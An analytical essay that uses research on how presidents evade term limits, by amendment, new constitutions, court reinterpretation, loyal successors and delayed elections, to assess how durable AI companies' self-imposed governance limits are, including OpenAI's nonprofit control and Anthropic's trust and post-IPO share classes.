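# Lasting Constraints on AI Companies: Lessons from How Presidents Evade Term Limits

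## Presidential term limits and the limits AI companies set themselves

A presidential term limit is a constitutional rule that caps how long, or how many times, one person may be president. Most countries with an elected president have one. Since 2015, several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also set limits on themselves. These include a nonprofit that controls the business, a trust that elects directors, a cap on investors' earnings, and a published promise to hold back a dangerous model. The people who write either kind of limit expect that someone powerful will eventually want to remove it.

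In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed presidents worldwide whose terms ran out after 2000. About a third tried to stay in office, all by using the constitution's own procedures rather than simply ignoring it. Scholars call this evasion, meaning that the president complies with the wording of a rule but escapes its purpose. A company can treat its own commitments the same way, though this is an inference from research on presidents, and the comparison is loose in places.

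### What a term limit is for

The main modern argument for term limits is that an election against an entrenched incumbent is a poor test of what voters want. A sitting president has name recognition, airtime and patronage, and given enough years can fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, cite Gideon Maltz's figures for African elections between 1992 and 2006, in which incumbents won 93% of the time and candidates who stood in place of an outgoing president from their own party won 52% of the time.

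*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes the term limit as a precommitment. Voters decide in advance to replace every president after a fixed time because they do not trust themselves to judge a popular leader well later. They accept that this will remove some presidents they would have liked to keep. The limit therefore matters only when the president could win again. Simón Bolívar warned that people grow used to obeying a long-serving ruler and the ruler grows used to commanding them, but he changed his mind once he held executive office himself.

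Term limits are useful even in autocracies. Versteeg and colleagues point out that rivals who expect a turn in power have less reason to plot a coup.

Critics object that term limits take a choice away from voters, and Alexander Hamilton argued that they could also remove an experienced leader in the middle of an emergency. Ginsburg and colleagues partly agree, treating term limits as default rules that a president with enough political support may overcome by amendment. On that view, some changes to a limit are legitimate, so whoever drafts the limit has to decide beforehand which changes would count as consent and which as evasion.

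Presidential term limits come in three common forms. By Dixon and Landau's count of presidential and semi-presidential systems in 2019, 57% barred presidents for good after two terms, as the United States does. Another 15% made presidents leave after one or two consecutive terms but let them return later. Another 8% allowed only one term ever, which in Mexico lasts six years. Most of the remaining countries had no limit.

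Drafters put presidential term limits in constitutions because a parliament can change an ordinary law by simple majority. Amending a constitution usually takes a supermajority, a referendum or both, and in most countries the courts can strike down a law that conflicts with it. The United States had no written limit until 1951. Presidents followed a custom of serving at most two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections in a row, and the Twenty-Second Amendment then made the custom law.

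### Bright lines and vague standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A bright-line rule fixes in advance both the fact that triggers it and the result that follows. The legal scholar Pierre Schlag's example is a ten-dollar fine for any sound above 70 decibels. A ban on "unreasonable" noise would be a standard, because somebody has to judge each case. A term limit is about as clear as a rule can be. Versteeg and colleagues observe that a citizen only needs to be able to count to know that a president's time is up.

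That clarity makes a term limit hard to break openly. The opposition needs no legal argument to show that a president has overstayed, and a president who wants to look lawful has to avoid such a visible violation. China's government routinely violates its constitution's article on free speech and has never amended it. Yet when Xi Jinping decided to serve beyond ten years, he and his allies amended the constitution's term limit in 2018, although they had little resistance to fear. A regime can keep professing a vague promise while ignoring it, but when the limit is a number, it has to change the text or find a legal way around it.

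A bright-line rule pushes an ambitious president to look for legal ways around it, and it covers only the act it names. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being "elected" president more than twice. The Yale law professor Akhil Reed Amar has argued that a president could therefore hold on to power for up to sixteen years by swapping offices with the vice president at the right moments.

Manoeuvres of this kind are examples of a wider practice that Tushnet (2004) named in *Constitutional Hardball*. Hardball consists of political moves that stay within existing constitutional doctrine but are "in some tension with existing pre-constitutional understandings", meaning the shared assumptions on which the written rules depend. The players believe that the stakes are very high and that a defeat might be permanent. Tushnet allows that their legal case may be only barely defensible.

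The fight over Merrick Garland is a clear example. In March 2016 President Barack Obama nominated Garland to a vacant seat on the Supreme Court. Senate Republicans refused to give him a hearing, and the seat was still empty when Donald Trump took office the following January. Fishkin and Pozen (2018) explain in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* that the Senate by long custom considers such nominees promptly, but has no clear legal duty to do so. They add that the lack of a legal breach sharpens the sense of foul play, since it keeps the matter out of court. A president who lawfully gets around a term limit fits Tushnet's definition well.

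### Five routes round a term limit

Versteeg and colleagues found presidents using five routes.

- On the amendment route, the president changes the text of the limit through the constitution's own amendment procedure, as Paul Kagame did in Rwanda.
- On the fresh-start route, which the legal literature calls the "blank slate" strategy, the country adopts a new constitution and the president treats the old limit as gone or the count as reset, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru.
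- On the reinterpretation route, an authorised interpreter, usually the highest court, declares that the limit does not apply or means something weaker, as sympathetic judges did for Evo Morales in Bolivia.
- On the loyal-successor route, or "faithful agent" strategy, the president hands the office to someone he can direct, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008.
- On the delay route, the president postpones the election that would end the term, typically citing political instability; Hamilton predicted that a leader in a final term would use a war this way.

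### Four kinds of limit on AI developers

The best-known limits that AI developers have set themselves are those of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The founders of both doubted that the profit motive would keep the technology safe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, links that doubt to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. If a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly ethical commitment, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and takes the money. Directors who want to stay in control expect this and drop the commitment themselves. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, and their remedies all move power from ordinary shareholders to a board or a controlling owner. The job of holding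 the company to its mission then falls to a particular person or body, called a guardian.

OpenAI's guardian is a nonprofit. OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit business in 2019, as its *Built to benefit everyone* recounts. Nonprofit control was meant to stop investors' interests from overriding the mission. OpenAI designed the arrangement itself, though it finished the current version only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation can also halt the release of a model. *November update*, an assessment of the restructuring by the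 advocacy group Not For Private Gain, highlights this power.

The Foundation's board is therefore the first enforcer, followed by the state attorneys general, who supervise charities. It is unclear how much the board's formal power matters in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days.

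Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust to guard its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and do this by electing a majority of the board, so that investors cannot vote in directors who would abandon the mission. Shortly before the company went public, the pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. However, Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check the terms on which shareholders could dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

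Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This form protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of the mission, but does much less to compel them to do so. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

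A profit cap limits how much investors may earn and gives the excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI put one in its for-profit arm in 2019, allowing the first investors to earn up to 100 times what they put in. The cap was meant to keep investors from taking all the profits if AI earned unprecedented sums. The nonprofit was the natural enforcer because it had the claim to the excess, but it also controlled the company that would later ask to remove the cap. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

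The last kind of limit is the safety policy, also called a scaling policy. A developer publishes rules that require certain safeguards, or a halt, when its models reach given capabilities, such as real help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The purpose is to settle the response before a profitable model is ready for release. This is precommitment in much the sense that Ginsburg and colleagues use the word, but with the large difference that the company making the promise also runs most of the tests and judges the results. Outsiders can enforce the policy only where a statute or contract gives them the right.

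The four include both what lawyers call rules and what they call standards. Limits on the board seats that a trust fills or on an investor's return are rules, because anyone who can see the documents can count the seats or divide the return by the investment. A duty to "balance" profit against public benefit is a standard. So is a good part of any safety policy, because somebody must judge whether a model has become capable enough to trigger it. If companies behave as governments do, they will escape the rules by amending them or restructuring the company, and will stop following the standards without changing the text. If this conjecture is right, an auditor would find evidence of the first in the record of changes to the documents and of the second in what the company did.

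### The questions to ask, in order

Anyone drafting a limit on an AI company, or judging whether an old one still binds, can use the five ways presidents evade term limits as a checklist.

1. Who can change the text? Amendment is the commonest route among presidents, and a company's charter, trust agreement and safety policy may each have a different amender and a different threshold.
2. Who can replace the whole document? A clause that takes a supermajority to amend protects little if a simple majority can move the business into a new legal entity whose charter lacks the clause.
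3. Who decides what the limit means, and when it applies? This covers both reinterpretation and delay. A company that must pause when a model becomes "dangerous" can define the word narrowly, or put off the test.
4. Who picks the guardians? A board can keep every one of its powers and still stop using them, if the chief executive has a hand in choosing its members.
5. Who would resist? Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed, and that courts seldom did. A company has no electorate to fill the streets, so the drafter has to name the people who would notice an evasion, and check that they have both the legal standing and a reason of their own to fight it.

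## What the record of term-limit evasion shows, and how far it applies to companies

The checklist relies on one survey, so its value depends on how Versteeg and colleagues counted cases. Two earlier global surveys covered presidents who outstayed their term limits but left out those who tried and failed, so they can't be used to work out how often attempts succeed.

### How Versteeg and colleagues counted

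The study began with every country whose constitution limited presidential terms at any point after 2000, except some very small states and a few awkward cases such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, which has three presidents. It then identified the years in which a sitting president's last permitted term was due to end, which gave 234 expiries in 106 countries. The abstract lists 234 incumbents, but the count is of expiries, so the same person can appear more than once. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia appears twice because he had the constitution amended to get past the limit he faced in 2006, then failed to get past the next one in 2010.

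The count stops in August 2018 and excludes any president whose last term was still running. It therefore leaves out Xi Jinping. China had already abolished his term limit, but his second term ran until 2023, and in principle he could still have left on time.

For each country, the team used news reports and academic literature to write a memo answering the same questions: how the president came to power, whether and how he tried to stay, how the public reacted, and why he failed, if he did. A native Spanish speaker wrote the memos on Latin America, but for most other countries the team relied on sources in English.

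A successful evasion is easy to identify because the president stays in office past the date he should have left. Failed attempts are harder to identify because politicians float ideas all the time. Versteeg and colleagues counted any formal step, such as starting an amendment or taking a case to court. If a proposal never got that far, they asked whether the president had done anything concrete to advance it and whether it had caused serious unrest or a campaign of intimidation. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia meets both tests. He bullied opponents over an amendment, had a bill ready, and dropped it the day before it was due in parliament because he saw it might lose. Talk of a third term for Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina brought crowds into the streets in 2012, but her case doesn't meet both tests because she never took up the idea. The team concedes that these judgments are subjective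 but says they affect only a few cases.

Six of the counted attempts at evasion were meant to help someone other than the sitting president. In Costa Rica, for example, former president Óscar Arias and his supporters asked the supreme court to strike down the term limit so that he could run again.

### Sixty attempts, forty successes

The team found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. The table sorts them by the main route the president used.

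| Main route | Attempts | Succeeded | Failed | Times used as a second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Fresh start | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Reinterpretation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Loyal successor | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Delay | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| All routes | 60 | 40 | 20 | 9 |

Some of the percentages in the original are wrong, so its counts are better for checking these numbers. For instance, it lists six attempts out of sixty as 15% instead of 10%.

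In the survey's introduction, Versteeg and colleagues write that 66% of attempts involved amendment and that the other four routes made up 44%. These shares add up to 110% because in nine attempts the president used a second route alongside the main one. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, for example, relied on a new constitution to restart his term count and also put off an election.

All nine of these combined attempts succeeded, but this may partly be because a president often has to survive in office for some time before a second route becomes available. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola was due to leave in 2002 and kept postponing elections until 2012. The delays kept him in office long enough to see the constitution of 2010 adopted, which he then used to restart his term count.

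Earlier presidents sometimes ignored the constitution outright. The survey cites nine cases between 1870 and 1993, but no leader did so in the 60 attempts. Versteeg and colleagues attribute the change to a different kind of authoritarian ruler, who holds elections and keeps a legislature, courts and a constitution because these make him look legitimate. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

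This finding depends partly on how the team classifies cases. A president who calls off an election and stays in office is close to an old-fashioned usurper. The team counts him as an evader who worked within the rules because he normally gives a reason, such as a civil war, and a court may accept it. A stricter reader could count some of these delays as open defiance, but that category would still include only a handful of cases.

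### What share of presidents overstay

The survey's headline figure is that one-third of presidents who reached the term limit tried to overstay it. Two-thirds of those attempts succeeded, so on these figures about 22% of presidents who reached the limit overstayed it.

The counts behind the headline give a figure lower than one-third. Sixty attempts in 234 expiries is 26%, and forty successes is 17%. Dixon and Landau, who cited the survey before it was published, put the share of attempts at "roughly 25%", which is close to the 26%. Sixty attempts would be a third only if there were about 180 expiries. Perhaps the headline leaves out presidents who died, resigned or fell to a coup before their last term ran out, but this is a guess.

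The political scientist Kristin McKie found a rate in the same range using a separate dataset. She counted 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms after the wave of democratisation that brought limits back into many constitutions. Of these, 30% tried to get round the limit and 70% stepped down. The safest summary is that between a quarter and a third of presidents try, and between 17% and 22% overstay.

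These averages combine very different countries. When Versteeg and colleagues set aside the strongest democracies, the share of presidents who tried to stay rose to about half. If two-thirds of those attempts also succeeded, about one in three of these presidents overstayed. McKie similarly found that the trend in electoral competition was the best predictor of how far a president got, from no extension to abolition of the limit.

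### The record since 2018

Presidents have continued to evade term limits since the survey closed. *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report by Grothe and Vaughan for the American democracy watchdog Freedom House, lists at least 36 countries, in a count that runs to July 2026, whose current leader had altered the limits or benefited from a change to them. Freedom House rates more than 85% of these countries "Not Free" and the rest "Partly Free".

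In 2025 alone, presidents in Cameroon, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, El Salvador and Guinea-Bissau cleared the way to stay in office longer. Not all of these changes concerned the number of terms. Djibouti's parliament, for example, removed an age limit so that Ismail Omar Guelleh, in office since 1999, could run for a sixth term. Other recent attempts failed, including Macky Sall's in Senegal in 2024 and Joko Widodo's in Indonesia.

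The figure of 36 countries is not comparable with the survey's 60 attempts. Grothe and Vaughan counted leaders now in power, including some who got past their limits twenty years ago, and did not count presidents who reached a limit and left. Their figure therefore shows how many countries currently have a leader who evaded a term limit, but it is weak evidence of whether presidents attempt evasion more often than they used to.

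Some lists for Africa include the presidents who left office. In *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023), the Africa Center for Strategic Studies sorted all 54 African countries in a table that it updated in June 2024. Leaders in 14 countries had evaded a limit and stayed for more than two terms, while 18 countries were upholding their limits. Eight countries had had coups that suspended or disrupted the constitution, eight had no two-term limit, and six had one that no president had yet reached. Leaders who had evaded limits had been in power for a median of 16 years, compared with an average of five years for leaders in the countries that upheld them.

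The Africa Center also links evasion to coups. Five of the eight countries with coups since 2015 had previously had a leader who evaded a limit, and those deposed leaders had ruled for a median of 30 years. But ten of the fourteen evaders had come to power through a coup, a civil conflict or military support, whereas most of the men in the global survey who tried to overstay had started out by winning elections. Because so many of the African evaders came to power this way, it is hard to say whether evasion damages institutions or mostly happens where soldiers already decide who rules.

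A newer list for sub-Saharan Africa, in *Holding the Line* from the National Democratic Institute (NDI), runs to January 2026. NDI is an American nonprofit that also supports campaigns to defend term limits. NDI lists 20 countries where leaders circumvented or removed term limits, 16 where presidents have consistently respected them, and seven where the limits have yet to be tested.

The lists classify some countries differently. The Africa Center lists Equatorial Guinea, which Teodoro Obiang has ruled for 47 years, among the countries that modified or eliminated the limit, while NDI lists it among those where the limit is still untested. The Democratic Republic of Congo is harder to classify. Joseph Kabila stayed two years past his limit while elections were postponed, then stepped down in January 2019. Versteeg and colleagues, who closed their survey while he was still in office, count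 his case as a successful delay. NDI lists Congo both as a country where the president failed to remove the limit and as one where the limit was circumvented. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Kabila violated the limit temporarily but left it in place.

### What evasion does to later elections

A president who evades his term limit usually still has to win an election, but the evidence suggests that these elections tend not to be fair. Evasion would do less harm if they were, because voters could then remove him.

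Part of the reason is that he is allowed to run. *Manipulating Term Limits in Latin America* (Corrales and Penfold, 2014) examined 125 presidential elections in eighteen Latin American countries between 1953 and 2012 and found that a right to re-election increases the incumbent's electoral advantage.

Elections also seem to be run less well after a president evades a term limit. A group based largely at the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, has studied this in two stages. The first covered 414 presidential terms in 63 African and Latin American countries between 1988 and 2019. It compared three ways of getting past a limit (a court ruling, a change by the legislature and a referendum) by looking at the next election in which the evading president ran. The outcomes included the perceived quality of the election, the independence of the body that ran it, irregularities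 on election day, vote buying, intimidation and the accuracy of the voter register. Elections after an evasion were generally worse, and those after a court ruling were the worst on most measures. The evidence for a difference between courts and the other two methods was weaker, since courts differed from legislatures by a statistically significant margin on only three of six outcomes, and from referendums on only two.

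One explanation for the court result is that a ruling lets a president skip the bargaining that an amendment requires, so he enters the election less constrained. Another is that a president can get such a ruling only if he already controls the judges, in which case he probably controls the election officials too. A simple comparison of later elections cannot distinguish between these explanations.

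The second stage, a 2025 conference paper by Sert, Batista and colleagues called *Undermining Democracy*, tries to do so. It extends the data to 428 terms in 67 countries, through 2023, and uses a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. The method compares countries where a president evaded his limit with a group of other countries, weighted so that its elections followed a similar path beforehand, to see whether the two paths diverge after the evasion. This would account for any stable difference between the countries, but not for a president who was tightening his grip on the courts and the election commission at the same time. The abstract says the findings "will confirm" the pattern but gives no estimates. Until estimates are available, the case against the court route in particular rests on the earlier correlations.

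### Why a success rate does not measure the strength of a rule

The table records too few attempts to show which route a constraint should block first. Fresh starts worked five times out of five and loyal successors only twice in six attempts. But if every route had the same two-in-three chance of success, five successes out of five would still happen about 13% of the time, three successful delays out of three about 30% of the time, and two or fewer successes in six attempts about 10% of the time. None of these results is rare enough to show that the routes differ.

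With so few cases, how each one is classified matters a great deal. One of the two successful loyal successors is Ilham Aliyev, who took over as president of Azerbaijan from his father Heydar in October 2003. Heydar was already gravely ill and having treatment in the United States, and he died within two months. Versteeg and colleagues count the case as a success but acknowledge that Heydar could have exercised power through his son only very briefly, if at all. Without that case, the loyal-successor route would have one success in five attempts.

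A bigger gap is that the data don't show which presidents wanted to stay on but never tried. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted to stay but dropped the idea because he knew it would fail. His is the strongest case for term limits in the survey, yet in the data he looks the same as a president who was happy to retire. Nobody can count such cases, so nobody knows how many of the presidents who left on time did so because of the rule. Versteeg and colleagues say that no study has estimated the causal effect of term limits on timely exits, and they point to the American two-term custom, which presidents kept for generations without a written rule.

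Presidents also choose the route they expect to work. A president whose amendment fails loses time, political capital and some of his reputation, so one who lacks the votes will usually leave quietly or try something else. Most of the failures in the table involved presidents who overestimated their support, which is easy to do in a country where people are afraid to criticise the president.

The success rate of attempts to evade a term limit can be a badly misleading measure of the limit's strength. Suppose a strong limit deters all but 1% of presidents from trying to evade it, but those few are so powerful that 90% of them succeed. Suppose half of all presidents try to evade a weaker limit, and 60% of them succeed. The strong limit looks much worse by this measure, even though fewer than 1% of presidents overstay it, compared with 30% for the weak one. The useful measure is the share of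 presidents who overstay when their terms expire, but the survey is too small to estimate this share separately for different designs of term limit.

Dixon and Landau warn that making a constitution very hard to amend can increase the pressure on a president to evade term limits another way, for example through the courts. Blocking amendment, the most common route, may therefore lead to fewer amendments without reducing the total number of evasions.

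### What carries over to companies

No published study seems to compare how presidents evade term limits with how companies treat their own commitments. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift explains why such commitments weaken, but it draws on the economics of takeovers, not on experience with constitutions. Any lesson for companies is therefore an inference, and there are no comparable figures for companies to support it. Nobody has listed every company commitment that came due and recorded whether the company kept it, changed it, or tried to change it and failed, as Versteeg and colleagues did for presidential term limits.

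One reason to apply lessons from presidents to companies is that both have influence over the procedure for changing their own constraints. A president who wants to stay in office usually has allies in the legislature that votes on the amendment, and often on the court that interprets it. A company's position is similar and sometimes stronger. Its directors normally have to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it, and its managers write the safety policy. Few presidents can rewrite a term limit on their own, but a company may well be able to rewrite a policy it published voluntarily.

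Both also stand to gain from the change. Dixon and Landau describe the president's situation as an "end game". Many constitutional rules hold because rival parties will face each other again, and each does better if both follow the rules. A president facing a permanent ban won't compete again. If he obeys, he is certain to lose the office and its privileges and gains only a somewhat better reputation. A company normally has to recruit, raise money and deal with regulators again next year, so breaking a promise can hurt it more than it hurts a departing president. But a founder whom the guardians could remove is in much the same position as a president in his last term. So is a company whose leaders believe that the next model will settle the competition for good, because they would then have little use for a reputation for keeping promises.

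Presidents' wish to look lawful is probably the pattern that applies best to companies. A company depends on courts to enforce its contracts and protect its property, and openly breaching its charter would invite lawsuits and frighten investors. This fits the conjecture that a company will change a precise rule rather than break it. The wish to look lawful offers less protection for promises that nobody can enforce, since a company can drop them without breaking the law.

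Several differences favour the drafter. A company cannot appoint the judges who hear cases against it, whereas presidents often got past their limits with the help of friendly courts. A company also answers to regulators it does not control, such as the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. Few presidents face any such outside authority. The closest equivalent is a regional court, and one such court was responsible for the only failed attempt to evade a term limit by reinterpreting it. But the advantage is limited, because a judge can rule only on a dispute brought by somebody with standing, and most decisions about what a safety policy requires are never reviewed outside the company.

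A president's rivals want him to obey the term limit because his departure opens the office to them, and they can campaign and organise to make him leave. A rival AI developer would also gain if a company kept a promise that delayed its product, but it usually can't enforce the promise. The rival's progress supplies the best argument for relaxing the limit, which is that holding back would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

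The most serious difference is that companies have no electorate, because popular resistance did much to stop presidents from evading term limits. But a company depends on people who can leave. An AI company would struggle without its leading researchers or its investors, whereas citizens can rarely threaten a president by emigrating.

Whether that threat protects a constraint depends on what the people making the threat want. The OpenAI staff who pressed for Sam Altman's return in 2023 opposed the board that was supposed to guard the mission. Investors have even less reason to defend a limit that costs them money, and they may leave a company because it kept a commitment. A drafter should count staff and investors as defenders only if they have a reason to want the rule kept, such as a belief in the mission that brought them to the company.

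Evasion is also harder to see in a company. The date a president must leave office is public, so Versteeg and colleagues could find the expiries first and then look up what happened. A safety policy's trigger may depend on a test result that only the company holds. If the company delays the test or decides that a borderline score falls just short, there may be no public event to record. A survey of companies that used the same method would find amended charters but miss much of the other evasion.

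Company limits may also be tested more often. A president reaches the end of his last term once every several years, while a developer may approach a threshold in its safety policy with each new generation of models. Small risks add up quickly when tests are frequent. If a limit had a 17% chance of failing at each test, and the tests were independent, it would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving four of them. At 22%, it would have the same chance of surviving three. Even at 5%, its chance of survival would fall below one-half at the fourteenth test. Real limits vary more than this, since some constitutions hold for generations and others fail the first time a president challenges them, and nobody knows the right figure for a company.

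## Check who can change the text

The amendment process is the first thing to check because presidents use it most. It was the main route in 40 of the 60 attempts that Versteeg and colleagues counted, and 15 of those 40 failed. They probably failed partly because a president who wants an amendment has to ask other people to vote for it, usually in public and on a date his opponents know in advance.

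### What a president needs to change the limit

Many constitutions require two-thirds or three-quarters of the legislature to approve an amendment, which is more than most ruling parties hold. A president then needs votes from smaller parties as well as the loyalty of his own. In 2002 Bakili Muluzi of Malawi fell three votes short of the two-thirds he needed. In 2006 the Nigerian Senate rejected amendments that would have given Olusegun Obasanjo a third term, even though his party held a large majority there. Members of a president's own party can have the best reason to refuse him, because some hope to succeed him.

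Some constitutions also require a referendum to amend them. Evo Morales narrowly lost one in Bolivia in 2016, and only after that did he turn to the judges who let him run again.

None of these hurdles slowed Paul Kagame. Rwanda's 2003 constitution limited presidents to two seven-year terms. Its amendment clause was strict on paper, requiring a three-quarters vote in each chamber of parliament and then a referendum to change the limit. In 2015 more than 3.7 million people, over half the electorate, signed petitions asking parliament to let Kagame stay. Legislators toured the country to hear opinions and reported that they had met only ten people who objected. Both chambers passed the amendment, and about 98% of those who voted in the December referendum approved it.

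A transitional clause in Rwanda's new constitution allowed Kagame to stay in office until 2034, even though the term limit looked stricter than before. The constitution shortened the presidential term to five years and kept the limit of two terms, but the clause let him serve another seven-year term before the count began. Anyone comparing two versions of a limit should read the transitional clauses as closely as the limit itself.

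The political scientist Javier Corrales, in his book *Fixing Democracy* (2018), attributes such outcomes to the balance of power between the president and the opposition. When Latin American countries rewrote their constitutions, presidents tended to gain power if they were much stronger than the opposition and to lose it if the two sides were about equally strong. If he is right, the size of a required majority is a poor guide to how hard the text is to change unless one also knows who holds the votes. A three-quarters majority is hard to reach in a divided parliament, but it was easy to reach in Rwanda because hardly anyone in either chamber was free to vote against the president.

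### Joint and separate votes

It also matters whether the people who vote on a change are counted together or in separate groups. The Philippine constitution, which limits a president to a single six-year term, lets Congress propose amendments by a vote of three-quarters of "all its Members", but does not specify whether the House and the Senate vote together or separately. The House has more than 200 members and the Senate has 24, so in a joint vote the House could reach three-quarters without any senators. In 2009 the House passed a resolution calling for a joint vote, and critics suspected a plan to keep President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo in power. The senators, who would have lost their veto, refused to take part.

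A company's charter, its founding legal document, raises the same issue. The charter can pool the votes of every class of stock, or it can require one class to approve a change separately, however few shares that class has. A small class can lose every pooled vote, but with a separate vote it can block a change, as the Philippine senators can when the chambers vote separately. Although the arithmetic is the same, the parallel with legislatures is an inference.

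### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 under the ticker ANT. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports an offer price of $83 a share and estimates from the final prospectus that the company will keep about $117 billion after fees. That includes a private sale of $26 billion in stock to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

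Anthropic wrote a new charter for its stock sale. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with regulators before the sale, defines five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
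| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, staff and founders | General matters, with one vote a share and 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's four seats to the founders' 50.1%, because the Class T share gives no say in general votes and the Class F share gives none in choosing the trust's directors.

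The founders' majority is fixed. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, all Class A holders together still have 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warned Class A buyers in its filing that they cannot change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

The largest outside investors hold Class N stock, so they can't vote at all. According to Zinner, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%. Their shares generally become voting Class A shares if they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, but those votes would still come out of the 49.9%.

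### How the founders cast their vote

The seven co-founders who own the Class F share include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. The seven decide by majority, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Wise noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026).

If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, so the public in effect decides. Seven members voting yes or no will always produce a majority unless somebody abstains, so a deadlock becomes likely only after a founder has left and the number is even.

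According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If the majority rule applies to whoever is left, two of the last three founders could end up in control. Selling stock does not weaken a founder's say. Each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and they could do so and still keep the whole 50.1%.

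Anthropic also plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms after Class F, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies adopted staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can replace only about a third of the directors each year. At Anthropic, a buyer also couldn't fill the trust's four seats, however many Class A shares it bought.

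### What it takes to change the trust's powers

By default, Delaware's corporation law lets a company change its charter if the board adopts a resolution proposing the change and holders of a majority of the voting power then approve it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class must also approve it in a separate vote, even if the charter otherwise gives it no vote.

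Under these default rules, if the founders wanted to take away the trust's right to elect directors, they would first need four of the seven directors to propose the amendment. The trust picks four, so at least one of its picks would have to agree. The founders would then need a general majority, which the Class F share alone supplies. Finally, they would need the consent of the trust, the only holder of Class T, so the trustees could veto the amendment.

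An override that works without the trustees' consent therefore has to be a term that the trust accepted in advance, in the charter or in its own trust agreement, rather than an ordinary amendment. Under that term, Class T would end or lose its rights if certain people voted for that. (A merger can also avoid a class vote, but it does so by replacing the document.) The listed company has made some provision of this kind. Class T has no expiry date, but KSL reports that Anthropic's filing covers what happens if the stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

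One mechanism involving a single board seat closely fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The seat that employees can decide

One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. When the trust chooses this person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of the employees. This rule is described in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) relays a TechCrunch report. Zinner, describing the final prospectus, also reports that one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give staff a class of stock for tie-breaking votes on some issues.

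"Tie-breaking" fairly describes what the rule can do. The trust freely fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders fill three. The designated director holds the seventh, so whichever side can count on that director has a majority.

Suppose the trustees want the board to delay a model and the chief executive does not. The trust's three ordinary directors support the delay, the founders' three oppose it, and the designated director sides with the founders. The trustees try to remove the designated director over this disagreement. They allege no misconduct, because there has been none. The nominating committee refuses to approve the removal and refers it to the employees. If the employees back the chief executive, the director stays and the trust loses four to three, even though it has used all its powers and nobody has amended anything.

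The founders do not control every step of this. The trust chooses who fills the designated seat, so the founders cannot install their own candidate, and the trustees can try to pick someone who will stand firm. The employees cannot act until the committee refers a case to them. But KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Anthropic can put her there because it qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, given the trust's power over the board, and so does not need an independent nominating committee.

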